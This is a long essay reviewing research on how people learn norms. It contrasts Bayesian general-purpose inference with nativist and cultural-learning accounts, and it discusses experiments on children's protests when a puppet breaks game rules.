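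The participants also changed their minds faster than the marble formula predicts. Under the formula, an adult who has learned a hundred act-based rules and then three consequence-based ones should give a probability of only about 4% that the next rule is consequence-based. An experiment would struggle to detect a shift that small. Participants may have treated the study's rules as a separate family, as a traveller might expect a foreign country's traffic laws to resemble each other more than they resemble the ones at home. General-purpose inference can handle families of rules, but the learner then has to work out which rules belong together.

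### Whom a rule covers

The same reasoning applies to the people a rule binds, and the published numbers allow a closer check. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon creatures. In most versions the creatures belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each labelled "against the rule". Participants judged whether other creatures were breaking the rule too.

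It is a suspicious coincidence if all four come from a group that makes up 20% of the island, but hardly surprising if the group makes up 80%. A learner who follows the size principle should therefore think the rule covers only the sampled group in the first case, and be less sure in the second. Ribbons were equally common in both groups, so a tendency to turn a group's habits into rules could not produce the difference between the cases.

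Partington and colleagues also ran a version of the study with 120 children aged five to eight. The table gives how often participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group, and how often a learner with no initial preference between the two rules would do so:

| Sampled group's share of the island | Learner with no initial preference | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
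| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers change in the direction the model predicts, but by much less. Partington and colleagues explain the gap by a prior preference for inclusive rules. Learners need some preference of this kind, because without it the best hypothesis would always be the one that covers only the examples, and nobody would generalise. But no single prior fits the adults' answers. By the formula, a learner who gave those answers would have to start out 99.6% sure that the rule was inclusive when the group was small, and only 69% sure when it was large. This is only a rough check, because the percentage of people who give an answer is not the same as one person's confidence in it, and some participants were probably guessing. It still suggests that people use the evidence less fully than the model does, possibly because they doubted that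 the examples in the video were picked at random.

The children's results depend on age. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to every ribbon-wearer they were asked about, including a visitor to the island, in 24% of the usable trials when the sampled group was small and 55% when it was large. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62% and 58%, so group size made little difference to their judgments, although it affected how children described the rule in their own words. In earlier studies, children as young as three and a half used this kind of statistical evidence to work out what somebody likes. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that learning norms may differ from inferring preferences in this respect. If children have a general ability to learn from samples by the age of four, defenders of the general-purpose account have to explain why they don't apply it fully to rules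 until about seven. Young children may expect rules to cover everybody, and hold that expectation too strongly for four examples to change it.

That explanation is reasonable, but it shows how much the account relies on priors. People seem to expect a rule to forbid a narrow set of things but apply to a broad set of people. A Bayesian model can accommodate these expectations or their opposites. The account makes a prediction only when it specifies what experience would have produced a given prior, as Ayars and Nichols did for act-based rules.

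### What nobody has mentioned

Families don't give children a rule for every seat in the house, so a child who knows that two chairs are off limits has to decide whether she may sit on the sofa. She could adopt either of two "closure principles": a principle of liberty, which allows whatever the rules don't forbid, or a principle of residual prohibition, which forbids whatever they don't allow. The legal scholar John Mikhail includes a closure principle in the innate moral grammar he defends, but Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, argue that people can infer the right one from how others teach them.

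The inference assumes a teacher who knows the rules and tries to be informative. Suppose the child thinks the sofa is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and that a parent listing forbidden seats would mention each one nine times out of ten. If the parent names two chairs but not the sofa, the probability that the sofa is forbidden falls from 1/2 to 1/11. If the parent had been listing allowed seats instead, the same omission would suggest that the sofa is forbidden.

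In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall and colleagues (2023), including Mikhail and Nichols, repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm for mice with four barns and a rule book containing only two rules. Half read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that they must not. Participants then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The first group gave an average of 1.93 and the second 5.74. Neither rule book mentioned the green barn, yet the two groups reached opposite conclusions about it, which a single fixed principle could not explain.

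The participants' task was easier than a child's in one respect, because they knew that the book had only two rules, whereas a child never learns that she has heard every rule. A quick inference about barns shows that people have the means to acquire a lasting belief in liberty this way, but not that they actually acquire it this way.

The results for obligations are less clear. Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. They tended to say that the green barn was not forbidden, as if a mouse that had made the required visits could then go where it liked. But 23 of 33 children aged four to six said it was not okay for Marky to go into the green barn. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children are strict about norms, or that they confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. They also note that American adults may put an unusual value on free choice.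 *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports that, among 120 children of the same ages, those who learned prohibitions were also restrictive about new actions until the age of five. A four-year-old who hears that the red and yellow barns are forbidden, and concludes that the green one is forbidden too, is not following the adults' reasoning. She may be generalising from the two forbidden barns to barns in general, as a learner of ordinary categories would.

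### Universal and relative norms

People treat some norms as holding everywhere and others as holding only for a particular group. Most people think stealing is wrong everywhere, but that whether one may wear pyjamas to school depends on the school. May reports that Nichols begins his explanation of this difference with the seasons. An Australian child learns that July is in winter and may assume this is true everywhere. Then she watches films in which July is in summer. She could make sense of the disagreement by concluding that each side is right about its own hemisphere.

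Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that agreement and disagreement can be evidence of the same kind about norms, and their experiments indicate that people use it. Suppose a claim is true for everyone and each person has a 90% chance of getting it right. Ten people who judge independently will then split five against five about once in 670 times. If the right answer instead varies from place to place, and each person is equally likely to come from a place with either answer, they will split evenly about a quarter of the time. An even split is therefore strong evidence that the claim is relative.

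This inference depends on people forming their opinions independently. If nine people copied their opinion from the tenth, their agreement is worth no more than one person's word. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that Nichols's defence of ordinary beliefs about universality rests on substantive assumptions, including the independence of moral beliefs. Children often learn moral beliefs from the same parents, schools and religions, so the objection is serious. But it mainly challenges the claim that the inference is *rational*. People might infer universality from agreement even when they shouldn't, as a child who has met only people from her own village would.

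### Learning a rule and seeing its point

*Learning social rules* objects that even a perfect inference from what adults call a violation recovers only the adults' rule. Narrow generalisation makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws, but people who reflect on a moral rule can ask what purpose it serves, then extend or change it to serve that purpose better. A law that lets men but not women vote is easy to learn from examples. It is much harder to think of a purpose for voting rights that applies to men and not to women, and someone who looks for one has a reason to reject the law.

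According to May, Nichols replies that the account is compatible with moral progress because different evidence can move people towards more inclusive rules. May doubts that this covers the important cases. American attitudes to gay people changed across age groups and religious denominations within a few decades, and he does not think this happened simply because an authority told everyone that the old rules were wider than they had thought. He thinks a larger factor was that people who loved a gay daughter or friend noticed that they could not consistently accept her relationship and condemn others like it. Guarini's first network could not reconsider its verdicts in this way. A learner with explicit rules is better placed to do so because it can compare and revise them, but the size principle does not explain how it revises them.

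### What the learner starts with

Bayesian inference chooses among hypotheses that the learner can already consider. In the experiments, one hypothesis is that the rule forbids producing an outcome, and another is that it also forbids allowing the outcome. A learner who can consider these hypotheses already has the concept of something being forbidden. If that concept is what makes norms special, the account doesn't explain how people acquire it.

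Nichols offers his theory as an account of a key part of moral acquisition, and he admits that it does not explain where people get concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong. Much of this gap is harmless, because people need the concepts of agent, intention and cause to understand any behaviour. Research on word learning also assumes that learners already have some concepts. In Xu and Tenenbaum's account, a child must be able to think of dogs and animals before she can wonder which of them "dog" means. The concept "forbidden" is different, because it is hard to see what use a learner would have for it outside norms. Perhaps she could build it from other concepts, such as what adults want and what makes them angry. But the experiments cannot show that she does, because the participants, including the five-year-olds, already understood what "against the rule" means.

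Researchers also dispute how much the experiments explain about real children. A nativist can accept that statistical learning *could* produce act-based rules but doubt that children get good enough evidence. Partington and colleagues note that nativists such as Mikhail point to fine distinctions that hardly anyone teaches explicitly, including the duty to rescue and the prohibition on unreasonable risks. Parents seldom state moral rules to young children, and what they do say is often just "no!" or "don't!" May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Children can learn rules about these through the size principle if they hear enough complaints about them, so the answer depends partly on what parents complain about. Nichols has the stronger case on simple rules, for which a few labelled violations are enough.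 But nobody has yet shown that a similar inference from a child's evidence would arrive at a rule such as the one about unreasonable risk, which requires weighing an act against its alternatives.

### Why a rule would move anyone

A learner could be certain that the narrow rule about the chair is correct and still not be motivated to follow it. Nichols answers that a basic form of rule representation automatically brings motivation with it, so people follow moral rules partly because they are built to follow rules in general.

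There is good evidence that adults follow pointless rules. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo report experiments in which 55–70% of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. Fear of punishment or concern for others would not explain their obedience. But these adults might have learned the habit of following rules from decades of praise for obedience. The other 30–45% broke the rule, so if representing a rule always produces some motivation to follow it, that motivation is often too weak to outweigh a cost.

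The anthropologist who knows where everyone in a household may sit, but feels no pull to comply, seems to be a counterexample to the claim that representing a rule motivates people to follow it. Nichols could reply that she represents only the fact that the family has a rule, while the child represents the rule itself, "don't sit there", and that only the child's representation would motivate. This is plausible, but it means the two don't differ in content that more examples could teach, since both may have inferred the same rule from the same scoldings.

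The answer also changes what "general-purpose" means. The statistical inference in Nichols's account applies to words, dice and seasons as well as norms. A built-in readiness to follow rules is general only in that it covers rules of every kind, from table manners to the prohibition on murder. Someone who thinks people have machinery specific to norms could accept this readiness with little change to their view.

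## The case that people have machinery specific to norms

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012, first published in 2006) propose that evolution has given people dedicated means of learning rules as well as a readiness to follow them. The alternative is that people are born ready to follow rules but work out what the rules are by ordinary inference. Sripada and Stich count a rule as a norm only if it holds independently of any law or institution, although a law may also back it. People comply with a norm partly for its own sake, and they tend to react to violations with anger, condemnation or blame. The rule about the grandfather's chair qualifies if the family keeps off the chair even when he is away and would resent a guest who sat there. A parking restriction doesn't qualify if drivers obey it only to avoid a fine.

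The model has two innate mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism picks up cues in people's behaviour that the local group has a norm, infers what the norm requires, and passes this to the implementation mechanism. It starts early in childhood and works automatically, though it may gradually shut down some time after adolescence. The implementation mechanism stores the rule in a "norm database", detects violations, and motivates the person to follow the rule and punish violations. Once a girl has inferred the rule about the chair, she should want to keep off it, notice when her cousin sits there, and feel like telling him off.

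Sripada and Stich leave several parts of the model open. They doubt that the cues must include punishment, because children acquire some norms before they have seen anyone punished for a violation. They also don't say whether the database holds sentences or remembered examples, such as someone hitting a defenceless child, to which people compare new acts. If it holds examples, Churchland could be right that people judge by similarity to stored cases, even if a dedicated system collects those cases and supplies the motivation.

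### Four lines of evidence

Sripada and Stich find it hard to see how the facts about norms could be explained without innate mechanisms specific to norms. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts most of the facts but argues that they don't show that the mechanisms are innate or specific to norms.

Norms are universal, even among culturally isolated societies, although their content varies within common themes. Nearly every society restricts violence, for example, but the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, whereas the Yanomamö of South America let people settle conflicts by force and prize displays of fighting bravado. Sripada and Stich therefore infer that people inherit machinery for acquiring norms rather than the norms themselves. Heyes suggests instead that societies could converge on roughly similar norms because they face similar problems of cooperation and their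 members have the same general abilities. The variety helps her argument, because convergence would be a poor explanation if every society had exactly the same rules.

The importance of norms explains why dedicated machinery for learning them would have been useful, but it is weak evidence that people have it. Norms regulate status, food and sex, so they affect how many children people have, and natural selection could have favoured those who learned them well. But reading is important too, and Heyes points out that it is too recent for people to have evolved machinery for it. Selection could instead have made small changes to general abilities, such as increasing attention to faces and voices.

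The developmental evidence is more specific. Children between three and five can tell normative rules from other social rules. A study of 15 small-scale societies found that much of the difference between societies in adults' norms of cooperation and fairness was already present among nine-year-olds. Sripada and Stich find it remarkable that children who learn that hitting babies is wrong also get angry at people who do it, though hardly anyone teaches them to get angry. Heyes replies that adults "leak" their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks about other people. A child may have seen adults get angry at rule-breakers dozens of times, and by age nine she has had years to learn what her neighbours consider fair.

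Sripada and Stich have better evidence about motivation. They describe an experiment in which 240 people played a game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. An investor therefore lost 0.6 units for each unit he invested, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone invested everything, each player ended with 32 units. If one player kept all his money and the others invested all of theirs, he ended with 44 and they each ended with 24.

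After each round, players could pay one unit to take three from someone else. The groups changed every round and the players were anonymous, so punishers could not benefit if the person they punished behaved better later. Even so, 84.3% of players punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so five times or more. In other experiments, people paid to punish unfairness they had only observed.

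Heyes agrees that people want to punish for its own sake, and notes that they punish even when the offender will never find out. But she doubts that this motivation is unique to humans or to norms, since laboratory rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight. She also thinks the games exaggerate it, because an experimenter is always watching. In more natural settings, onlookers seldom give anything up to punish someone. This is consistent with Sripada and Stich's view, because they claim only that people have the motivation, and other motives may outweigh it. The rodents are not a close comparison either, because a hamster's enjoyment of fighting doesn't explain why people direct their anger at rule-breakers in particular.

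### Moral grammar

Early development would be stronger evidence of innateness if children knew things they had no opportunity to learn. In his "poverty of the stimulus" argument about language, Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is too little to account for the grammar they acquire, so they must have inherited part of what they know. John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and others have argued the same way about morality, though Sripada and Stich did not do so about norms.

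Dwyer (2008), in *Mind Your Morals*, starts from the fact that people can judge indefinitely many cases, including new ones. Philosophers have tried to capture the pattern in these judgments with principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with both good and bad effects if the agent neither aims at the bad effect nor needs it to bring about the good one. In the train cases, the death on the side track is a side effect of saving five people, whereas the stranger's body is the means of stopping the train. Mikhail's version of the argument, which Lopez (2018) discusses, uses the same distinction and the legal concept of battery.

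Few parents teach their children about means and side effects. Dwyer adds that children develop the capacity for moral judgment whether or not they receive much explicit moral instruction. She concludes that they inherit a "Universal Moral Grammar", a set of constraints that limits which moralities they can acquire, as universal grammar limits which languages they can acquire. She doesn't think double effect itself is innate, because it is too coarse. Before anyone could judge an act, the mind would have to apply more basic principles to identify its causes, intentions and consequences. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, use a large web survey and data on patients with brain damage to argue similarly that unconscious principles underlie some moral judgments and that people could not have learned these principles from explicit teaching.

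Children also learn without explicit teaching, for example by hearing excuses such as "I didn't mean to" and seeing which ones adults accept. A poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would have to show that this evidence is also insufficient, but Nichols's statistical account suggests that a few examples are enough for some distinctions. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, accepts that morality is widespread but is not persuaded by the evidence that it is innate.

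Even a successful argument might not show that the inherited part is specific to morality. Dwyer accepts that some of the abilities moral judgment uses, such as recognising agents, are not unique to it, and she thinks it unreasonable to demand a sharp boundary around the moral domain before research can begin. That is fair for starting research, but a claim that the machinery is specific to morality needs some such boundary.

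### Rules in the head

Heyes also objects to defining norms as rules. A written rule such as "Drive on the right" is clear enough, but what a rule in someone's head would be is much less clear. If it is a sentence, the definition assumes an answer to a question that research is supposed to settle. If it is not, nobody has explained how it differs from any other mental representation. An observer can describe almost any regular behaviour with a rule, whether or not the people have one in mind. Calling norms "standards" doesn't help, because a standard can be what is good or merely what is common.

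She proposes to start from three kinds of behaviour:

- **Compliance** is acting in ways that others in the group approve of and avoiding what they forbid.
- **Enforcement** is reacting well to approved behaviour and badly to forbidden behaviour.
- **Commentary** is saying what people ought or ought not to do.

Researchers can observe all three without deciding in advance what goes on in people's heads. Westra and Andrews (2023) sympathise with Heyes's criticism but ask what compliance is, if not compliance with a rule. They prefer the term "normative regularities", meaning patterns of conformity that a community maintains by encouraging conformity and discouraging deviation. Heyes (2022) wrote her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, before the commentaries appeared in print. She answers that compliance is whatever part of a person's behaviour other people's reactions maintain.

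This definition avoids mentioning rules but covers too much. A family's laughter can maintain a girl's joking, yet nobody thinks she is obliged to joke. Commentary would distinguish her joking from following a norm, since the family says "you mustn't sit there" but not "you must tell jokes". Toddlers and animals offer no commentary of their own, so the distinction is harder to draw for them.

### General learning and a learned skill

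Heyes thinks two kinds of psychological process produce normative behaviour. One kind is implicit. These processes are fast, automatic and inherited, and many other species have them. For example, a small child who gets a hug for giving away a toy becomes more likely to give again, just as she learns to reach for a toy because reaching gets her one. She can also learn by watching another child get a hug for giving.

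The same processes could produce intrinsic motivation. Suppose a Victorian child gets smiles and attention whenever he stands up for an adult who enters the room. Over time, the feeling of standing up in that situation becomes rewarding in itself, and he does it even without the smiles. If this is right, intrinsic motivation to comply doesn't show that people have an inherited mechanism for norms.

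Enforcement can begin almost as simply. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and usually find unexpected events unpleasant. When the cousin sits in a chair that is normally empty, the girl feels uneasy and is unfriendly to him. This may discourage him from sitting there again, even if she didn't intend that or know there was a rule.

The explicit processes become influential in middle childhood, when children start to represent what other people expect. They build a new way of thinking from general reasoning and their understanding of other minds, with help from conversation. The girl can now think that nobody is *allowed* to sit in the chair, argue about exceptions, and interpret her unease as guilt or indignation. Heyes calls this a "cognitive gadget", a specialised mental skill that people learn from one another, just as they learn to read and write. Groups whose way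 of thinking about norms worked relatively well passed it on to more people.

She cites several findings in support of this:

- Children in China help those whom they have seen helping others from the age of three, whereas children in Germany begin at five.
- Parents who use more auxiliary modal verbs, a class that includes "must" and "should", have children who use more of them.
- Six-year-olds usually can't extract a moral from a story, but they can when they explain the story to an adult.
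- Between the ages of 5 and 86, people with more years of formal education score higher on tests of moral reasoning.

Most of these findings are correlations. Parents influence their children through genes as well as through the verbs they use, and people who stay in education longer may differ in other ways. Tests of moral reasoning also measure how well people talk about norms, which schooling could improve without changing how people learn norms. The story experiment is better evidence that conversation has an effect, but it concerns one narrow skill.

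### The poverty–wealth scheme

Heyes extends Chomsky's argument into a general test for comparing her account with the nativist one. Researchers would first ask whether a child's surroundings contain enough usable information for the child to learn an ability. If they do, researchers would then ask what the ability varies with.

| Information available to the child | What the ability varies with | Likely source |
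|---|---|---|
| Too little ("poverty") | Not what she could have learned | Genetic inheritance |
| Enough ("wealth") | What she can learn alone, or by the simple social learning that many animals have | Individual learning |
| Enough ("wealth") | What she can learn only through distinctively human ways of learning from others | Cultural inheritance |

Researchers can compare ages, individuals or groups within one society, different societies, or different species. Suppose a three-year-old can tell "not allowed" from "not usual". Her age alone doesn't show whether she inherited or learned this ability, so researchers would need to record what she had heard and seen. If children whose families rarely talked about what was allowed could make the distinction only later, that would suggest cultural learning. If they could make it just as early and had no other way to learn it, that would suggest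 inheritance.

None of the commentators on Heyes's article challenged the scheme, but how much information is enough depends on the learner. A child who already has the concept "forbidden" and a few candidate rules can learn a lot from three scoldings, while a child who only tracked rewards would learn much less from them. So evidence that children receive a wealth of information has to come with an account of how they use it.

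Heyes also wants experiments in which rival theories predict different results, and suggests one to test why children protest when a puppet departs from what an adult has just done. Researchers would first reward the children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If children protest because unfamiliar actions are unpleasant or because they expect to miss a reward, they should now object when the puppet *copies* the adult. If they have inferred a norm from the adult's action, the rewards should make little difference.

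The second prediction is doubtful. A child who is praised for doing the opposite might reasonably infer that this is what people are supposed to do. She would then protest against copying because she had learned a norm, so a reversal would fit both theories. The other suggestion, to make the "right" and "wrong" actions equally familiar, avoids this problem.

### Between the two accounts

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with many of Heyes's criticisms of nativism but think she attributes too little to young children. They point out that two- and three-year-olds enforce norms in some contexts and not others, and that many of the experiments controlled for how familiar the actions were. In their view, children start with abilities richer than reward learning but not specific to norms. These include shared intentionality, the capacity to act and see things together as "we". A toddler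 with this capacity would not need an inherited database of norms to grasp that an action is wrong by the standards of a game.

Heyes objects that supporters of this theory have mostly tested its predictions without checking whether a rival theory predicts something different. That is a reasonable complaint about the research as a whole. But if two actions are equally familiar and children protest against only one of them, familiarity does not explain the difference, even if the experimenters did not set out to rule it out.

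Another objection is that a skill as useful as thinking about norms should have become innate. Genes that made it easier to acquire would have spread until children needed little help from others. Heyes responds with research on fear, which found that snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers, but that people seem to learn about both in the same way once they are paying attention. She infers that evolution adjusts what the mind attends to and finds rewarding without changing the central learning processes. This weakens the objection, but people may not learn about norms in the same way they learn about snakes.

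### Inherited or learned

"Specific to norms" can mean that people inherit machinery for norms, or that their way of thinking about norms becomes specialised through learning. The accounts differ mainly in which of these they accept:

| Account | What people inherit | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sripada and Stich | Mechanisms for acquiring norms and acting on them | The group's norms |
| Dwyer | Constraints on which moralities a child can acquire | The local morality |
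| Schmidt and colleagues | Shared intentionality and other abilities not specific to norms | The group's norms |
| Heyes | General learning, attention and motivation | The group's norms and a specialised way of thinking about them |

Machinery specific to norms conflicts with the view that people learn norms by general-purpose inference only if that machinery is inherited. A general learner can become a specialist, as Ayars and Nichols's participants did when a few examples changed what kind of rule they expected next. So evidence that adults process norms quickly and involuntarily doesn't show that the process is innate. Reading is learned, and Heyes notes that practised readers can't easily switch it off either. She also accepts that the philosopher Kim Sterelny may be right to doubt that the learned skill is a distinctive way of thinking, since it could be ordinary reasoning about a distinctive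 subject.

The conflict also depends on which part of the machinery people inherit. An inherited acquisition mechanism with its own way of inferring rules would be an alternative to general inference, but inherited motivation is compatible with general inference, and Nichols himself combines the two by adding a built-in readiness to follow rules. Sripada and Stich's evidence supports inherited motivation better than it supports a dedicated way of inferring rules. The punishment experiment shows that people will pay to enforce a standard of fairness, but the players were adults who had learned that standard long before, so the experiment doesn't show how they learned it.

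## What children's enforcement of rules shows

An adult who pays to punish a free-rider has had decades to learn that free-riding is unfair. But an experimenter can show a three-year-old a new activity and find out within half an hour whether the child expects others to do it the same way.

Psychologists mostly look for normative protest, in which a bystander who isn't affected objects that someone is doing something the wrong way. Compliance is weaker evidence that a child understands a norm. A girl who keeps off her grandfather's chair may only want to avoid a scolding, but she has no obvious reason of that kind to tell her cousin to get off it. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello make the same point in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011). Preschoolers could obey norms just to please adults, but that wouldn't immediately explain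 why they scold others for breaking them.

### The puppet's mistakes

Before the game with the red and blue die, Rakoczy and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one task, an adult got a block into a gutter at the end of a board in two ways, by pushing it with a bat and by tipping the board. For some children, the adult called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tipping as an accident. For others, the adult presented both as equally good things to do. Then Max, a hand puppet who had been away, came back and tipped the board. In the first version, he first announced that he was going to dax. Every child took part in two tasks of each type, with different objects.

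The researchers called an objection normative if it used normative words ("It does not go like this!") and imperative if it only told Max what to do ("Take the stick!"). Three-year-olds made more normative objections when Max's action was a mistake than when it wasn't. Two-year-olds didn't, but when the researchers counted imperatives as well, both age groups objected more to mistakes. Liking the stick wouldn't explain this difference, because a child who said "Take the stick!" for that reason should have said it just as often when tipping was allowed.

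Children in the neutral version never learned a rule, so this experiment couldn't test whether they would apply a rule only when it was in force. The die game could, because all 24 three-year-olds learned the rules in every task, and Max always did the same thing after different announcements. The children often objected when he had said he would dax, but hardly ever when he had said he would build. In a version without the die, 24 two-year-olds also objected more when Max was making a mistake, but almost never in normative words.

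A child's silence is harder to interpret than a protest. During a warm-up, Max made practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed. Children who corrected these mistakes were more likely to protest later (a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age). Some of the quiet children may have noticed that Max was breaking the rule but been too shy to interrupt.

### How little it takes

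In those experiments an adult had named the game, and in the first had also marked one action as a mistake, so the children might have learned the norm from what the adult said. Schmidt and colleagues removed the game names and all normative language. They tested 64 three-year-olds in four groups of 16. The adult either addressed the child by name and made eye contact, or sat at another table and never looked at the child. He also either handled the objects as if he knew exactly what they were for, or looked puzzled and seemed to make something up. He then did the same thing with the objects in every group. After the child took a turn, Max did something different.

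The table shows how many of the 16 children in each group objected to Max at least once in four tasks:

| | Adult seemed to know the objects | Adult seemed to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 | 9 |
| Adult ignored the child | 14 | 8 |

Children objected in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether he had addressed them made no difference. This is some evidence against the theory of "natural pedagogy", which holds that signals such as eye contact lead children to treat what they see as general knowledge. Teaching may still have effects that a count of protests does not measure. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) suggest that children may rely more strongly on a conclusion they drew from a teacher's demonstration, even if they would have reached the same conclusion without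 being taught.

The children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they may have just been objecting to anyone who did the task differently from how they had done it themselves. Schmidt and colleagues therefore looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the adult fully. Children protested in 70% of these if the adult had seemed confident and 42% if he had seemed to improvise, so their own copying doesn't explain the whole difference. But in the 20 tasks in which a child hadn't copied the adult at all, the three-year-olds almost never protested.

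Even the improvising adult produced protest in roughly a quarter of tasks. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) calls three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children in the study happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. The children copied this and then protested when somebody else did something different with the junk. They didn't treat the action as a norm if the stranger had marked it as an accident.

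A child who reasoned by Bayes' theorem would learn very little about whether there is a rule from seeing what the stranger did with the snail shell. Suppose there are a hundred things one could do with it. If there is no rule, the stranger has a one in a hundred chance of choosing that particular push. If there is a rule, the child has no idea which action it requires, so the chance that it requires that push is also one in a hundred. Because the push is equally likely either way, she can infer only what the rule would be if there were one. Her belief that there is a rule must therefore come from what she expected beforehand or from something in the stranger's manner. The adult's confidence in the earlier experiment was evidence of the second kind, because people are more likely to look sure of themselves when they are following an established practice.

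The children may also have been less convinced than they sounded. A child risks little by scolding a puppet, so one who cares about doing things properly might protest on only a weak suspicion that the puppet broke a rule. If so, counting protests would exaggerate how many norms three-year-olds believe in, just as counting the chairs a cautious child avoids would exaggerate how many the child thinks are off limits.

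### Where a rule holds and for whom

In the experiments that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, three-year-olds criticised members of their own group more than outsiders for departing from an arbitrary game rule. This gives some reason to think that they understood the rule as belonging to their group. Preschoolers made no such distinction when somebody did harm or used a method that couldn't work. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that this is because such acts are not wrong merely by convention. Drawing with the wrong end of a pencil, for example, doesn't work for members of any group.

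Children's tendency to object more when members of their own group break rules has two possible explanations. *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012) argues that children identify with their cultural group and want to preserve its ways of doing things. But children also expect more conformity from members of their own group than from outsiders, so they might object more simply because an unusual action by a group member surprises them more.

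Children's responses to disagreement are harder to explain in terms of surprise. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds and several puppets discussed how to play a new game. If everyone agreed on a rule, the children later enforced it. If anyone dissented, they didn't, even when 90% of the group had been in favour. Yet children will infer a norm from one stranger's purposeful action with a snail shell. The two results are compatible if children take a purposeful action as a sign that a practice already exists, and open disagreement as a sign that it doesn't exist yet.

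By age five, children can make up norms. In one experiment, children who had to operate an apparatus together devised rules for who did what. They then taught the rules to newcomers in phrases like "One should do it this way!", as though they had discovered the rules rather than invented them.

Children also excuse some violations more readily than others. Preschoolers refrained from protesting when someone had been forced to do harm, but still protested fairly often when someone had been forced to sort objects incorrectly. We would expect this if they treat harm as something people are to blame for, and incorrect sorting as a mistake regardless of who is to blame.

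### Copying useless steps

When an adult taps a box three times and then opens it, many children who watch will tap the box too, although the tapping visibly does nothing. This is called over-imitation, and it has three main explanations. The child may think the tapping helps open the box, she may want to get along with the adult, or she may think tapping is part of how one opens the box.

These explanations predict different reactions when Max opens the box without tapping. If she thought tapping was necessary to open the box, she has now seen that it isn't, and she has no reason to correct him. If she tapped to please the adult, what Max does shouldn't matter to her. She has a reason to protest only if she thinks tapping is part of the activity, because then Max has done it wrongly even though he opened the box. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that children do protest in such cases, and that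 they leave out the useless step themselves when the aim is to be efficient. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) likewise conclude that their results favour the normative explanation over the other two.

There is also evidence that people copy less selectively. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. It argues that this is hard to reconcile with social explanations and fits better with a habit of copying everything somebody does on purpose. That is a good argument against the idea that people copy to get along with the person they are watching, but a weaker one against norm learning. Three-year-olds inferred norms just as readily from an adult who ignored them, so people may see a norm even without interaction. The copying results alone can't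 settle this, and some over-imitation may well be habit, but habit doesn't explain why children protest.

### Other reasons to protest

Heyes thinks that young children could protest without any idea of a norm, because they dislike surprises and missed rewards. She thinks they have also learned that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" are "pushy words" that get other people to change what they are doing. She doubts that the children were stating a norm, since they had seen one person do something once and nobody had approved of it.

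On this account, the confident adult had more effect than the puzzled one because, Heyes suggests, children have often been rewarded for copying adults who act without hesitation. The account can also be extended to the die game. When Max says he is going to dax, the child expects him to roll the die and is surprised if he builds instead, but the child isn't surprised if Max has said he is going to build. A child who was simply good at predicting Max would therefore protest in the right context, which may look like the clearest sign that a child understands a rule.

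Heyes also cites a study in which preschoolers saw an adult rip a page out of a library book. The children who protested differed from the others in an early brain response to pictures of people doing harm. This response reflects perception and attention rather than deliberate thought. The finding fits her account, but a child who knows a rule well may also notice quickly when somebody breaks it.

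Looking at *whom* children correct is a better way to separate surprise from an understanding of norms. In an experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds watched one character talk about what another was doing. If the speaker said that the actor was doing something and he wasn't, the children objected to the speaker. If the speaker told the actor to do something and he didn't, they objected to the actor. In both cases the words didn't match the action, so dislike of the mismatch can't explain why the children objected to different characters. They seem to have understood the difference between the shopper's list and the detective's. Heyes could reply that children learn separately, from rewards, whom to object to in each situation. That is possible, but it requires a separate history of rewards for each new result.

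The same experiment shows why protest isn't a sign of *social* norms specifically. Children object to false statements as well as broken rules, some of them at age two. During the warm-ups they objected when Max tried to draw with the wrong end of a pencil. Schmidt and Rakoczy count truth and effective action as norms too, and in that broad sense protest is good evidence that children understand norms. But if a norm is a standard that some group holds, a single "No!" doesn't show whether the child has noticed a broken rule, a false statement or bad technique. To tell these apart, one has to look at what makes the protest stop, because dissent among the players removes a game rule but doesn't change which end of a pencil writes.

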